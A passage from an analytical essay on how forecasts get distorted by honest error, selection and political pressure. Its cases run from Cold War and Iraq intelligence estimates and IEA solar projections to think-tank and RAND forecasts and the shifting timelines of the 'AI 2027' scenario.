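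The panel had a legitimate complaint, because US estimates in the 1960s had repeatedly predicted too few Soviet missiles. A 1989 CIA review found that the agencies' forecasts since the mid-1970s had erred the other way, overstating how fast Soviet nuclear forces would modernise. Team B may have contributed to that, but so may an honest attempt to correct the earlier underestimates.

### Iraq's weapons

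The October 2002 estimate on Iraq said that the country had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It forecast that Iraq could make a nuclear weapon within a year if it obtained fissile material from abroad, but otherwise probably not until 2007 to 2009. After the US-led invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991.

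Much of the case that Iraq was building nuclear weapons depended on aluminium tubes it had tried to import. Most agencies thought the tubes were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. Energy Department experts correctly thought they were more likely for ordinary rockets. Friedman suggests that asking how likely it was that Iraq was building nuclear weapons may have made analysts too ready to say yes, as his survey participants were. Asking them to divide 100% between centrifuges, rockets and other uses would have forced them to consider the alternatives.

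Fear of missing a threat probably mattered as well. The agencies had underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War and had failed to prevent the attacks of September 2001. Mandel and Barnes mention "accountability ping-pong", in which agencies blamed for one type of error then tolerate more of the other.

The evidence on political pressure is mixed. In August, before the agencies wrote the estimate, Vice President Dick Cheney publicly declared that there was "no doubt" about Iraq's weapons. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in 2004 that it had found no evidence of officials pressuring analysts to change their judgments. A presidential commission agreed in 2005, but added that the climate had not encouraged analysts to question the accepted view. Such a climate can influence analysts even if no one gives them orders.

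The clearest distortion came at publication. The secret estimate used phrases such as "we judge" and included a dissent from the State Department's intelligence bureau, which saw no compelling case that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The public version, released the same month, dropped many of these qualifications. "We judge" is a weak signal of doubt, but removing it turned an opinion into a statement of fact. Honest error can't explain the differences between the confidential and published versions, although comparing them doesn't show who wanted the changes or why.

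In all three cases, analysts had better evidence about what a country could build than about what it intended to. Forecasts of civilian technology have a similar weakness, because a laboratory result may show that something is possible but not that anyone will pay for it.

### Global Trends

The US National Intelligence Council, which oversees National Intelligence Estimates, also published the *Global Trends* reports between 1997 and 2021. The reports contain many statements about technology but few that anyone could score for accuracy.

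A companion study to the 2008 edition named six technologies that could affect American power by 2025: the internet of things, energy storage, service robots, biofuels, clean coal and technologies for slowing ageing. It had no separate entry for artificial intelligence. Connected devices and batteries did become important, but clean coal barely spread. In 2012 the council was more specific, writing that shale drilling could make the United States energy independent within 10 to 20 years. The country became a net energy exporter in 2019, slightly earlier than forecast.

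The 2021 edition, *Global Trends 2040*, predicted that AI would benefit almost every aspect of life by 2040. It described artificial general intelligence as a future system that might match or exceed human understanding, but gave no date or probability for it. The report ended with five scenarios for the world in 2040, also without probabilities. Avoiding false precision over two decades may have been sensible, but it left the report consistent with almost any pace of progress in AI.

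No later edition has appeared, because the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) closed the responsible unit in August 2025. ODNI accused the unit of breaking professional standards and working against the president's priorities in its last draft. Former White House officials rejected the accusation.

ODNI's analytic standards require analysts to explain their sources, express uncertainty and consider alternatives. An outsider with the draft could check whether it met these standards, but ODNI didn't publish the draft with its accusation. Conflict with the president's priorities isn't evidence of bias, since the same standards require analysis to be independent of politics. An honest forecast about climate change, for example, could conflict with one president's policies and support another's.

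The unit's defenders have a problem too, because a long-range report could favour a policy without containing a false sentence, through the analysts' choice of which trends to include and which scenarios to describe. Readers can look for such a lean in the earlier editions, which are public, but they can't tell whether the 2025 draft had one.

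## Energy agencies' forecasts of solar power

Unlike the *Global Trends* reports, energy agencies' outlooks give figures that anyone can check. The International Energy Agency (IEA) has projected the growth of renewable power in almost every annual *World Energy Outlook* since the 1990s, and industry statistics soon show how much capacity was installed. Few official bodies have published so many numerical forecasts of a fast-growing technology. The IEA also depends on its member governments for funding, and many of them have strong opinions about energy.

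### Two decades of low projections

The table compares five editions of the outlook with what happened. Capacity, the most a plant can produce at any moment, is in gigawatts (GW); a large nuclear reactor has about 1 GW. Annual electricity generation is in terawatt-hours (TWh). The projections come from Energy Bulletin for the 2000 edition, the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2008* (2008) for the 2008 edition, DW's *Is the IEA underestimating renewables?* (2018) for the 2010 edition and pv magazine's *EuPD Research* (2011) for the 2011 edition. The 2022 figure comes from a later pv magazine article by Lopez, Keiner and Breyer, who studied the outlooks from 1993 to 2022. TaiyangNews' *IEA* reports the agency's expectation for 2026.

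| Edition | Projection for solar | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 18 GW worldwide by 2020 | 402 GW by the end of 2017 |
| 2008 | 6 GW in China by 2020 | About 250 GW |
| 2010 | About 85 GW worldwide by the end of 2017 | 402 GW |
| 2011 | Yearly generation to rise by 720 TWh between 2009 and 2035 | The IEA expects a rise of about 600 TWh in 2026 alone |
| 2022 (net-zero scenario) | Yearly additions to peak at 657 GW in 2040 | 593 GW added in 2024 |

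Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* discusses a well-known chart by Auke Hoekstra that plots successive outlooks against actual installations. Each outlook started from the latest figure for yearly installations and projected that they would stay at about that level for decades. Installations kept growing, so the next outlook repeated the error from a higher starting figure.

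For years, a reader could have reliably predicted that the next outlook would raise its solar figures, which is a possible sign of distortion. But the editions all missed the same boom, so their errors aren't independent.

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency of the Energy Department, had a similar problem with wind power. Koomey recalls finding three levels of arbitrary limits in its main model around 1999, which held wind back even in scenarios with high carbon taxes. The EIA was also too optimistic about nuclear power. Its 2008 outlook projected that world nuclear capacity would rise from 374 GW in 2005 to 498 GW in 2030, according to International Mining's *World energy use projected to grow 50% between 2005 and 2030*. DW puts capacity in 2017 at only 353 GW.

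### "Scenarios, not forecasts"

The IEA usually replies that critics have misunderstood the outlook. A spokesperson told DW in 2018 that it contains "scenarios, not forecasts or predictions", based on actual government policies. A projection that assumed existing policies isn't proved wrong if governments later adopt stronger ones.

The policies listed in the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2010* (2010) lend this defence some support. The main scenario included Chinese government targets for wind, nuclear and hydropower in 2020, but no capacity target for solar. A Chinese solar target of 20 GW appeared only in the scenario with much stronger climate policy. By 2020 China had more than twelve times that capacity, a level that hardly anyone had announced or promised in 2010.

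But the defence doesn't apply to the IEA's shorter-range publications, which it does call forecasts. PV Tech's *Is the IEA continuing to downplay global solar growth?* (2019) argued that these had also seriously understated actual installations. In 2021 the agency raised its near-term forecast for wind and solar by another 25%, according to Carbon Brief's *‘Exceptional new normal’: IEA raises growth forecast for wind and solar*.

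Weak policy assumptions also can't explain the low solar figures in scenarios that assume strong policy. The net-zero scenario works backwards from a climate target, yet in the 2022 version yearly solar additions peaked in 2040 at a level the world nearly reached in 2024. The scenario needs to describe only one route to its target, so building more solar than it contains doesn't refute it. But its low solar figures suggest that the modellers thought other routes were cheaper or easier.

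The assumption that policy will not change also becomes harder to defend each time it proves wrong. Each edition may be defensible as a conditional forecast, but an agency that kept repeating the assumption without a warning would mislead anyone who used the forecasts for planning.

### Costs, models and motives

Much of the error came from underestimating how fast costs would fall. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 projections of the annual fall in solar system costs between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year and none was above 6%, but costs fell by 15% a year. Over ten years, that lowered costs by 80%, compared with 23% at the average projected rate. The projections came from large models of energy and climate that many research groups use, so the IEA was not the only forecaster to make this mistake.

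The usual alternative is an experience curve, which links the cost of a product to the total amount ever made. Koomey puts the historical fall for solar panels at 20–25% each time cumulative production doubles. That makes the flat projections look odd. If the world had 400 GW at the end of 2017 and added 100 GW a year for twenty years, it would have 2,400 GW:

number of doublings = log₂(2,400 ÷ 400) ≈ 2.58

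fall in cost = 1 − 0.80^2.58 ≈ 44%, or 1 − 0.75^2.58 ≈ 52%

Panels would cost about half as much, yet annual sales would not rise. Experience curves are also uncertain, and *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey et al., 2017) presents a method for using them to forecast probability distributions instead of single figures.

The IEA's starting costs may also have been out of date. PES, a trade magazine, objected that the outlook put the cost of solar power in the United States and Europe at 23–24 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2012, even though large American projects were selling it for less than 6 cents in 2013. This comparison exaggerates the gap because tax credits helped American projects charge less, but the magazine's overall estimate was that the IEA's costs were two to three times too high.

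Koomey infers from the gaps between scenarios that the modellers treated policy as the main or only cause of solar growth. In the 2017 outlook, renewing expired policies almost doubled yearly installations by 2040, and adding tougher ones doubled them again. Koomey also suspects that the model contained built-in limits on solar and wind, to represent the difficulty of running a grid on variable power, but doesn't show that it did. Lopez and colleagues point to a more specific limit. The model appears to have included only large batteries owned by utilities, leaving out those in homes and electric cars, which could store a lot of solar power cheaply. (They favour a fully renewable energy system and have published much higher solar scenarios of their own.)

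These reasons for low projections are honest if the modellers believed their assumptions. An official agency might also keep its solar figures low to avoid looking like an advocate for renewables. That would be shading, since a high solar forecast would have stood out from what most governments and companies expected.

Private forecasters also underestimated solar, even though their clients pay for market information and have little reason to punish them for optimism about it. PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* reports that in 2019 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected yearly installations to level off at 120–125 GW through 2024. The industry soon installed about 135 GW. BloombergNEF, a research firm, has acknowledged that its forecasts were almost always close to the actual figure or significantly below it. The IEA's errors can therefore be explained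 without a caution specific to official agencies, although private firms may have copied the IEA or feared looking foolish themselves.

The IEA's slowness to correct its forecasts is more awkward for the agency. *World Energy Outlook Underestimates Renewables* (de Vos and de Jager, 2014) publicised an assessment by one of the IEA's own renewable-energy programmes, but the agency did not make a major change to its assumptions about the cost of financing wind and solar until 2020. The 2020 outlook projected record solar installations every year from 2022 to 2040, according to PV Tech's *IEA*. Six years is a long time to respond to a known error, though large models change slowly and the agency eventually changed this one in the direction its critics wanted.

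### Too high on nuclear power

The agency's forecasts for other technologies were not also too low, as they should have been if it were simply cautious about new things or afraid of being blamed for hype. The 2010 outlook projected 470 GW of nuclear capacity by the end of 2017, more than 110 GW above the actual figure. In *Hits and Misses*, a summary of the study by Lopez and colleagues, Pielke adds that actual nuclear generation has trailed every target-driven scenario since 2010. The outlooks of 2006–2008 also projected a huge increase in coal power, though the agency had cut that projection substantially by 2010.

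Critics have offered a political explanation for the forecasts. Sven Teske, a researcher in Sydney, told DW he had heard unofficially that the amount of nuclear power in the scenarios was "basically dictated". Hans-Josef Fell of the Energy Watch Group argued that the agency acts on behalf of the governments that oversee it. Neither offered a document or named a witness to support his claim.

The published assumptions explain much of the nuclear error without any need to suppose secret instructions. The main scenario in 2010 assumed that Japan would add nine reactors by 2020 and that Germany would cancel its plan to close its own. After the Fukushima accident a few months later, Japan shut down its reactors and Germany went back to closing its own. Governments also announce nuclear plants many years in advance, while households and companies buy solar panels without a national plan. Member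 governments' hopes for nuclear power can therefore openly influence a scenario built on official plans, which will also miss much of the solar boom.

Earlier editions don't fit well with the claim that the agency favoured nuclear power. Nuclear Engineering International's *WEO 2004 Installed capacity reference scenario* lists 382 GW of nuclear capacity in 2020, hardly more than in 2002. The same edition has 326 GW for all renewables except hydropower in 2020, a figure that solar alone had passed by the end of 2017. In 2008 the agency projected that China would have 25 GW of nuclear power, 45 GW of wind and 6 GW of solar by 2020. China's official counts were about 50, 280 and 250 GW. All three projections were too low, nuclear by a factor of two and solar by a factor of about forty.

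Carbon capture and hydrogen are harder to judge because the IEA's high figures for them appear mainly in scenarios that show what a climate target would require. The IEA's *Scenarios in the World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025) lists slower deployment of both among the reasons for raising near-term emissions in its net-zero scenario. Offshore wind is a clearer case of over-optimism because the IEA had forecast its growth. The IEA's *Global renewable capacity is set to grow strongly, driven by solar PV* cut the growth outlook for offshore wind by around a quarter in a single year, citing policy changes, supply problems and rising costs.

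The agency was better at projecting overall energy demand, and Lopez and colleagues found those projections largely accurate. In *Historical Variation of IEA Energy and CO2 Emission Projections*, Fazendeiro and Simões (2021) found that, on average across six outlooks, the agency projected that electricity use in the rich OECD countries would grow by 41% between 1994 and 2010. It grew by 32%. In China it grew by 354%, about twice as much as projected. Together, these errors seem to reflect a belief that the energy system would keep its existing structure, with large power stations and steadily rising demand, more than general caution.

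### The dispute over the 2025 outlook

By 2025 the main complaint had reversed, and the US government was accusing the IEA of favouring clean energy. Republican senators had criticised its modelling since March 2024. In July 2025 Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, called the IEA's projected peak in fossil-fuel use "total nonsense" and warned that the United States would either reform the agency or withdraw. The United States pays 14% of the agency's budget, according to the Irish Times' *Oil and gas demand to rise for 25 years* (2025).

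That November the IEA brought back its Current Policies Scenario, the source of the headlines about rising oil and gas use. It had dropped the scenario in 2020 because it found such a path "difficult to imagine" in the circumstances, according to Evans and Nam (2025), in *IEA*. This time the IEA discussed the scenario in detail before the others and put it first in the data tables. The scenario assumes that electric cars' share of sales in India and the United States never rises above its current low level. It also keeps yearly solar additions near 540 GW, according to Mercom India's *Global Renewable Capacity to Reach 4,600 GW by 2030*, which resembles the flat projections of the 2010s.

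The IEA denied that it had acted because of American pressure. It told The Irish Times that the outlook was more uncertain than before and that member governments had expressed interest in multiple scenarios. In its published explanation, the IEA said it had dropped the scenario during the turmoil of the pandemic and now saw merit in revisiting it. It did not mention its earlier doubts about whether the path was plausible. But the United States had just cut support for wind, solar and electric cars, which made a scenario with little further climate policy more relevant than it had been in 2020.

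Outside the agency, both supporters and critics of the change attributed it to Washington. The Institute for Energy Research, which welcomed it, wrote that Wright had "forced" the agency to return to reality-based data. Bill Hare, head of the research group Climate Analytics, complained of "a zombie scenario from the past" (quoted in Beer, 2025, *IEA Puts ‘Poison on the Menu’ But Maintains Net-Zero Scenario*). The columnist Javier Blas thought U.S. pressure was just one factor, according to Energi Media's *IEA to project continuing oil and gas growth as U.S. arm-twisting intensifies*.

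The National Center for Energy Analytics' *The return of realism in global oil forecasts* objected that all the scenarios in the previous outlook assumed countries would meet their energy-transition goals. This overstates the problem, because the Stated Policies Scenario has never automatically assumed that governments meet their targets. But the critics were right that a planner might want to see what happens if governments add no policies to those already enacted. Such a projection will probably be too high for fossil fuels if governments do keep adding policies. ACCR's *Investor bulletin IEA 2025 World Energy Outlook* found that the 2025 version of the scenario projected 11% less fossil fuel in total up to 2040 than the 2015 version.

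Wright's threat and the scenario's return four months later are both documented, but nobody has published evidence that the threat caused the return, such as an internal plan for the 2025 outlook from before the pressure began. The Stated Policies Scenario would be a better place to look for distortion, because readers often treat it as the agency's real expectation. In 2025 it projected more fossil fuel use than in the previous edition, with coal use in 2030 about 6% higher and the peak in gas demand delayed to 2035. However, American policy had changed, and the scenario still showed coal at or near its peak and oil peaking around 2030. The IEA attaches no probabilities to its scenarios, so an outsider can't tell whether the agency's own expectation changed by more or less than the scenario did.

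If the IEA was trying to satisfy Washington, it didn't succeed. In February 2026 Wright was "definitely not satisfied" with the scenarios and wanted the agency to drop its net-zero scenario, according to Euronews' *US energy leader slams IEA's net zero agenda* (2026). IENE's *US To West's Energy Watchdog* (2026) reported that he gave the agency a year to abandon its support for net-zero goals or risk losing the United States as a member. According to Carbon Brief's *IEA ‘erases’ climate*, the ministers' meeting that week ended without a joint statement for the first time in nine years, and its summary did not list climate change as a priority. But Evans (2026) found in *IEA* that the outlook published in November, three months before Wright's deadline, kept the net-zero scenario alongside the other two.

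## Think tanks, funders and the demand for striking forecasts

Governments pay for the International Energy Agency's outlook every year, whether or not its forecasts are striking. Most think tanks have to compete for the attention of donors, journalists and officials, and a forecast of dramatic change helps them get it. This can influence what the public reads even if no researcher misstates a belief, because think tanks and their funders make choices before and after the researchers form their estimates.

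### Four places where selection can happen

A think tank's forecasts depend first on whom it hires. Suppose nine qualified people apply to the institute in the running example, and their honest estimates of the arrival date are spread one per year from 2031 to 2039. If the institute hires three of them at random, the expected average of their estimates is 2035. If it hires the three who expect the technology soonest, the average is 2032. Team B, the 1976 panel on Soviet military power, reached its pessimistic view in much the same way, through the selection of its members.

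Funders choose which questions researchers study. A foundation worried that a technology will arrive early may pay for a study of what would happen if it arrived in 2030, while nobody pays for a study of arrival in 2045. Even if each study is sound, someone who finds ten reports about 2030 and none about 2045 will probably think early arrival is more likely than the researchers do.

The institute also decides which results to publish. Suppose five of its teams make honest, independent estimates that scatter around 2035 with a standard deviation of three years. The earliest of the five will be about 2031.5 on average. If the institute publishes only that one, its forecast will be about three and a half years too early on average, even though the team that produced it believes it.

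Finally, someone picks a number for the headline. If the best estimate is 2035 with a standard deviation of 7 years, there is a one-in-four chance of arrival by 2030, so "Technology could arrive by 2030" is a true headline even though the forecast is 2035.

These choices count as distortion only if an institute aiming for accuracy would have chosen differently. Hiring people who expect a technology to arrive early isn't distortion if the institute chose them because they have the best forecasting records. Biased hiring is the hardest of these choices to detect. Comparing an internal memo with a press release could expose a misleading headline, but not biased hiring, because the analysts believe what they publish.

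### RAND's experts look ahead

RAND, a think tank that began as the research arm of the US Air Force, published an early and influential technology forecast, *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964). Gordon and Helmer sent four rounds of questionnaires to six panels of experts, who never met as a group. Between rounds, the experts saw a summary of everyone's answers and could revise their own. RAND researchers designed this procedure, called the Delphi method, to keep the most outspoken experts from dominating the result.

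The experts estimated the date by which each development would have an even chance of having happened. For the widespread use of drugs to change people's personalities, the panel's median estimate was 2050 at first, 2000 a round later and 1983 in the last round. Gordon and Helmer reworded the question between rounds and the panel's membership changed, so the 67-year shift may have had little to do with learning.

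The study left plenty of room for selection. Of the 82 people who took part, 35 worked at RAND and another 7 were RAND consultants. The science panel failed to agree on 39 of its 49 items, and Gordon and Helmer chose 17 of those at their own discretion for further questions. In their summary, they highlighted a few "thought-provoking examples". None of this shows they favoured exciting forecasts, and they stated that they could make no claims for the reliability of the predictions.

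Most of the people who later reviewed the forecasts had ties to the study. Gordon (2016), in *The Delphi Method*, calls the study a RAND "best seller" and, in a "cursory review", lists 13 forecasts as on target and five as big misses. That would be a success rate of 72%, but the review doesn't compare the forecast dates with what happened. It also leaves out some apparent failures, such as mining the ocean floor, which the panel had expected sooner than some of the developments Gordon counts as successes.

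Some of the successes are also too vague to score. The panel expected "reliable weather forecasts" by 1975, and Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* asks what level of accuracy would count as reliable.

RAND's own retrospective, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), concludes that many of the predictions came true. Bauman is generous about some of the others. The panel had suggested that people would breed intelligent apes and cetaceans for menial work, and Bauman points out that armed forces were already training marine mammals in 1964.

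Some forecasts missed by being too modest. The population panel expected about 8 billion people by 2100, fewer than a simple extrapolation would have given, but the world already had 7.8 billion by 2020.

Kreling's *Should we trust the oracle?* describes how researchers asked the contributors to a 1969 Delphi study to assess their own predictions years later. The forecasts were too optimistic, and many contributors had become thoroughly disillusioned with the project.

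### Herman Kahn's hundred innovations

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who had worked at RAND, co-founded the Hudson Institute in 1961. In 1967 he and a colleague, Anthony Wiener, published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century".

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts grade the list. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, the grades ranged from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"), with 2 meaning "Okay" and 3 "Not Yet", and a forecast counted as accurate if its average grade was 2 or lower. About 45% of the forecasts met that standard, compared with about 80% of those about computers and communication. The four worst included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

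Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90–95% of these estimates. If they gave each innovation a 90% chance and 45% of them happened, their average squared error (the Brier score) was

0.45 × 0.1² + 0.55 × 0.9² = 0.45

Giving every innovation a 50% chance would have scored 0.25, which is much better. Muehlhauser considers a milder reading, in which "very likely" meant about 65–90%. But Kahn and Wiener also published a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, with odds as high as five to one, or 83%, so they presumably thought the innovations on the main list were more likely than that.

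The Hudson Institute's overconfidence could have been sincere. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, argues that the institute projected the historical pace of change in materials, transport and medicine forward from 1966, and that anyone who did this would have expected far more than happened. Such a projection would have been too low only in electronics.

Still, Kahn had little reason to be cautious. Muehlhauser quotes a biographer who credits the book with establishing Kahn in "a second public career" as the leader of futurology. Albright scored the book's forecasts 35 years after its publication, almost two decades after Kahn's death. Kahn was therefore rewarded before the outcomes were known, whereas in the contest model the outcome decides who wins the prize.

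### How scoring changes the record

Futurists who grade themselves tend to report better results. *How Accurate Are Your Forecasts?* (Hines, 2009) grades 107 forecasts for 2025 that Hines and two colleagues published in 1997. One was that energy use per person in rich countries would fall to 66% of its 1990 level. Hines rated it "on track" but noted that it would fail if present trends continued.

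Hines later put this group's accuracy at about 67%, and reported that the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed 78% for his own predictions. Hines then graded Kahn and Wiener's list strictly and found that 49% of the innovations had clearly happened by 2000 and another 25% were close. Counting the near misses as successes would have raised the score to 74%, which is similar to the scores futurists give themselves.

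The best-known favourable result comes from the military. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 forecasts for 2020 from five sources written in the 1990s or shortly before, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a thriller. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each technology existed, and could give partial credit. The table shows how the result depends on the scoring rule. The third figure comes from adding up counts in the paper, which doesn't report it as a measure of accuracy.

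| What counts as accurate | Score |
|---|---|
| Average of all grades, with partial credit | 76% |
| At least half true | 81% |
| More than half true | 73% |
| The research still looks promising | 89% |

In *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, a summary for NATO's defence college, Kott and Perconti (2025) put the accuracy of such forecasts at "76% or better, depending on how an accurate forecast is defined".

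Kott and Perconti made other decisions that affected their results. They dropped statements that were too vague to judge, which removes some of the worst forecasting from the sample. They turned "it is possible, if research goes well" into "it will be available by 2020", so an author who had only called something possible could get full credit for predicting it. They counted a technology if any country had tested a working system, even if no army had adopted it. They didn't count important technologies that the forecasters had missed altogether, which Kott and Perconti acknowledge is a serious limitation.

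Kott and Perconti held senior posts at the US Army Research Laboratory, and they conclude that such forecasts can help manage research spending. That gives them an interest in a good result, but they explained their choices openly, and there is no evidence that this interest influenced the grades.

They contrast their result with a study by Fye and colleagues, in which only 14% of long-range technology forecasts succeeded. That study counted a forecast as successful only if its error was within 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted year. In the running example, if the institute publishes its honest forecast of 2035 in 2026, the technology has to arrive within 2.7 years of 2035, which has only a 30% chance. If arrival at any time up to 2035 counts, the chance is 50%, and the institute could raise it to 67% by publishing 2038 instead.

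Strict scoring rules can also be unfair. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, commissioned a follow-up study with a method like Fye's. The study marked a 1975 forecast about space antennas in 1985 as wrong by 13 years, because the antennas were already in place in 1972.

If near misses count as hits and the forecaster's own colleagues do the scoring, an institution risks little by making a striking forecast that predicts too much. Often it can expect no scoring at all. Open Philanthropy found no sign that the people who made or funded the most prominent long-range forecasts had ever checked their accuracy, although Gordon's informal list is a partial exception.

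### Fame and accuracy

Philip Tetlock's long-running study of political experts, published in 2005, suggests that the media don't reward accuracy either. The experts most in demand were more overconfident than less prominent ones. This correlation doesn't show that fame makes people worse forecasters. Journalists may simply prefer guests who sound certain, which would give a think tank that wants coverage a reason to hire the same people.

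Expertise made little difference in Tetlock's study. Scores reproduced by Open Philanthropy imply that, on forecasts a few years ahead, experts' stated probabilities differed from actual frequencies by about 16 percentage points, compared with about 14 points for people forecasting outside their own field. Readers therefore can't assume that an expert's forecast is well calibrated just because a newspaper quoted it.

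### A scenario with a year in its title

The AI Futures Project is a small nonprofit that, according to EA Crux Project's *AI Futures Project*, relies entirely on donations and grants. In April 2025 its researchers published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over coding and then AI research during 2027. They called it their "best guess" about what the arrival of superhuman AI might look like and said they aimed for predictive accuracy.

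In November 2025 they added a note "to prevent misunderstandings", explaining that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year for artificial general intelligence (AGI) and that their medians were "somewhat longer". One of them, Eli Lifland, has since reported having had a median of 2030 for a "superhuman coder", a milestone the scenario places in early 2027. The team's model had produced December 2028, but Lifland chose a later date to allow for mistakes in the model.

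A most likely year can honestly be well before the median. Technologies can't arrive in the past but can arrive very late, so the uncertainty is lopsided. Suppose the institute in the running example gives an even chance of arrival by the start of 2035, nine years after it publishes, and puts about two thirds of the probability between 2030 and 2044. If the waiting time follows a lognormal distribution, a common lopsided curve, its spread is about 0.7 and

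most likely waiting time = 9 × e^(−0.7²) ≈ 5.5 years

The most likely date is then mid-2031, but the chance of arrival by that date is 24%. If the institute called its report *Technology 2031*, the title would accurately give the most likely year, but most readers would take it to mean that the technology will arrive by then, which the institute considers unlikely.

This gap is the clearest evidence of selection for *AI 2027*, because the authors have confirmed it themselves. It doesn't show why they chose the year. A scenario has to happen on particular dates, and the most likely year is a natural choice. Kokotajlo and colleagues also argued that concrete predictions would let people check later who had been right. But the year also makes a good headline, and a title that gave the date as probably around 2030 would have attracted less attention.

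### Objections to the model

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. This length has been doubling every few months, and much of the argument about the team's model is over whether the doublings are getting faster.

Suppose full automation of coding is ten doublings away. At four months each, that takes 40 months. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the one before, it takes

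4 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) ÷ 0.1 ≈ 26 months

On the second curve, the task length would become infinite after 40 months. Two people who agree on all the data so far could therefore disagree about the date by more than a year, and there is little in the data to show which of them is right.

The team has conceded much of this. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that people disagree strongly about the curve, that this can lead to "vastly different predictions", and that nobody knows what task length would amount to full automation. They responded by adding two other methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates.

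Kokotajlo found the agreement encouraging, but the same few people had chosen the inputs for all three methods. The AI Futures Project admitted in a footnote that its forecasters might have been subconsciously biased toward confirming their existing views. They had tried to choose the inputs before looking at the results, except that Lifland looked at the results of a simple version first. Such bias involves no intent to mislead, and outsiders could test for it by asking people with different views to choose the inputs.

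### From 2027 to later and back again

The team has changed its forecasts several times. In the table, an "automated coder" is an AI system so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A "superhuman AI researcher" is more advanced, and the company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

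| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI most likely in 2027; Lifland's median for a superhuman coder is 2030 |
| December 2025 | Medians for an automated coder are late 2029 (Kokotajlo) and early 2032 (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | The same medians are now mid-2028 and mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier again; Kokotajlo gives even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the authors think a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027 |

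Lifland's first revision moved his forecast back by more than a year, even though the new forecast was for an automated coder, a slightly easier milestone than a superhuman coder. People who wanted only attention would have had little reason to publish a later date.

The team also graded itself more strictly than RAND did. In Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, they estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027 would stretch to 51 months and end in mid-2029. Averaging the individual predictions, instead of grouping them first, would have given a more flattering 75%, but they considered that a worse measure. (They later raised the main figure to about 75% as more data came in.)

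AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributed the April change mainly to faster progress in coding than the team had expected. The change in November was much larger and depended mostly on one source. METR had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, with access to internal data and staff. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR estimated that the test scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR guessed that AI itself now accounted for perhaps 80% of the extra speed. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, turned this into a single figure for how much AI was speeding up progress, which works out roughly as

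1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

The team's August models had given a speed-up that large by November a probability of less than 4%, so a big revision was reasonable if the figure was right. But the figure is uncertain. Under other assumptions about how hard the tests were, METR's estimate of 1.9 ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, which would put the speed-up from AI between about 1.1 and 2.5. METR called the 80% a guess. The public version of its report also omits the evidence it used to rule out faster growth in computing power as the cause, so outsiders can't check that reasoning.

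The November forecast is also conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI development by much. The team had adopted this assumption explicitly only in August. Before that, some of the forecasters had been making it and others hadn't given it much thought. If, for example, the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is 60% without a slowdown, and there is a 25% chance of a slowdown that would delay it beyond 2027, the overall chance is 0.75 × 60% = 45%, which is slightly unlikely rather than likely.

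### Does the sequence show exaggeration?

An honest forecaster's revisions should be hard to predict. The team moved its dates later in 2025, then earlier three times in 2026. After the first of those three moves, the next two would go in the same direction by chance about one time in four, so the run is weak evidence. If it does mean something, it suggests that the team had been too slow to move its dates earlier. Exaggeration would more likely have produced an early date followed by revisions to later dates.

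The revisions don't rule out every kind of distortion. Researchers famous for forecasting 2027 might welcome a reason to return to that date, and the team did subtitle its November update with the claim that the intelligence explosion will happen in 2027 "after all". The team also wants companies to pause or slow frontier AI development, and an early date makes that seem more urgent. But people who sincerely expect superhuman AI next year have good reason to want a pause. Nobody has produced an internal estimate that differs from the published ones, so deliberate exaggeration remains a suspicion.

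Kahn could publish in 1967 without worrying much about being checked in 2000, but readers of the new forecast will know by the end of 2027 whether a superhuman AI researcher has arrived. Even if one has, that won't show that 2027 was the right headline in April 2025, because an event with only a one-in-four chance can still happen.

### The pull toward respectability

Other critics think research organisations make their forecasts too tame. In an online debate about long-range forecasting, one critic argued that think tanks and consultancies care so much about looking respectable that they probably forecast somewhat worse than the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. The critic's main example was an Open Philanthropy report on nanotechnology, which opens with a US government definition and relies heavily on two official reviews. The critic thought the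 authors reasoned from an intuitive idea of nanotechnology and included the definition to make the report easy to defend.

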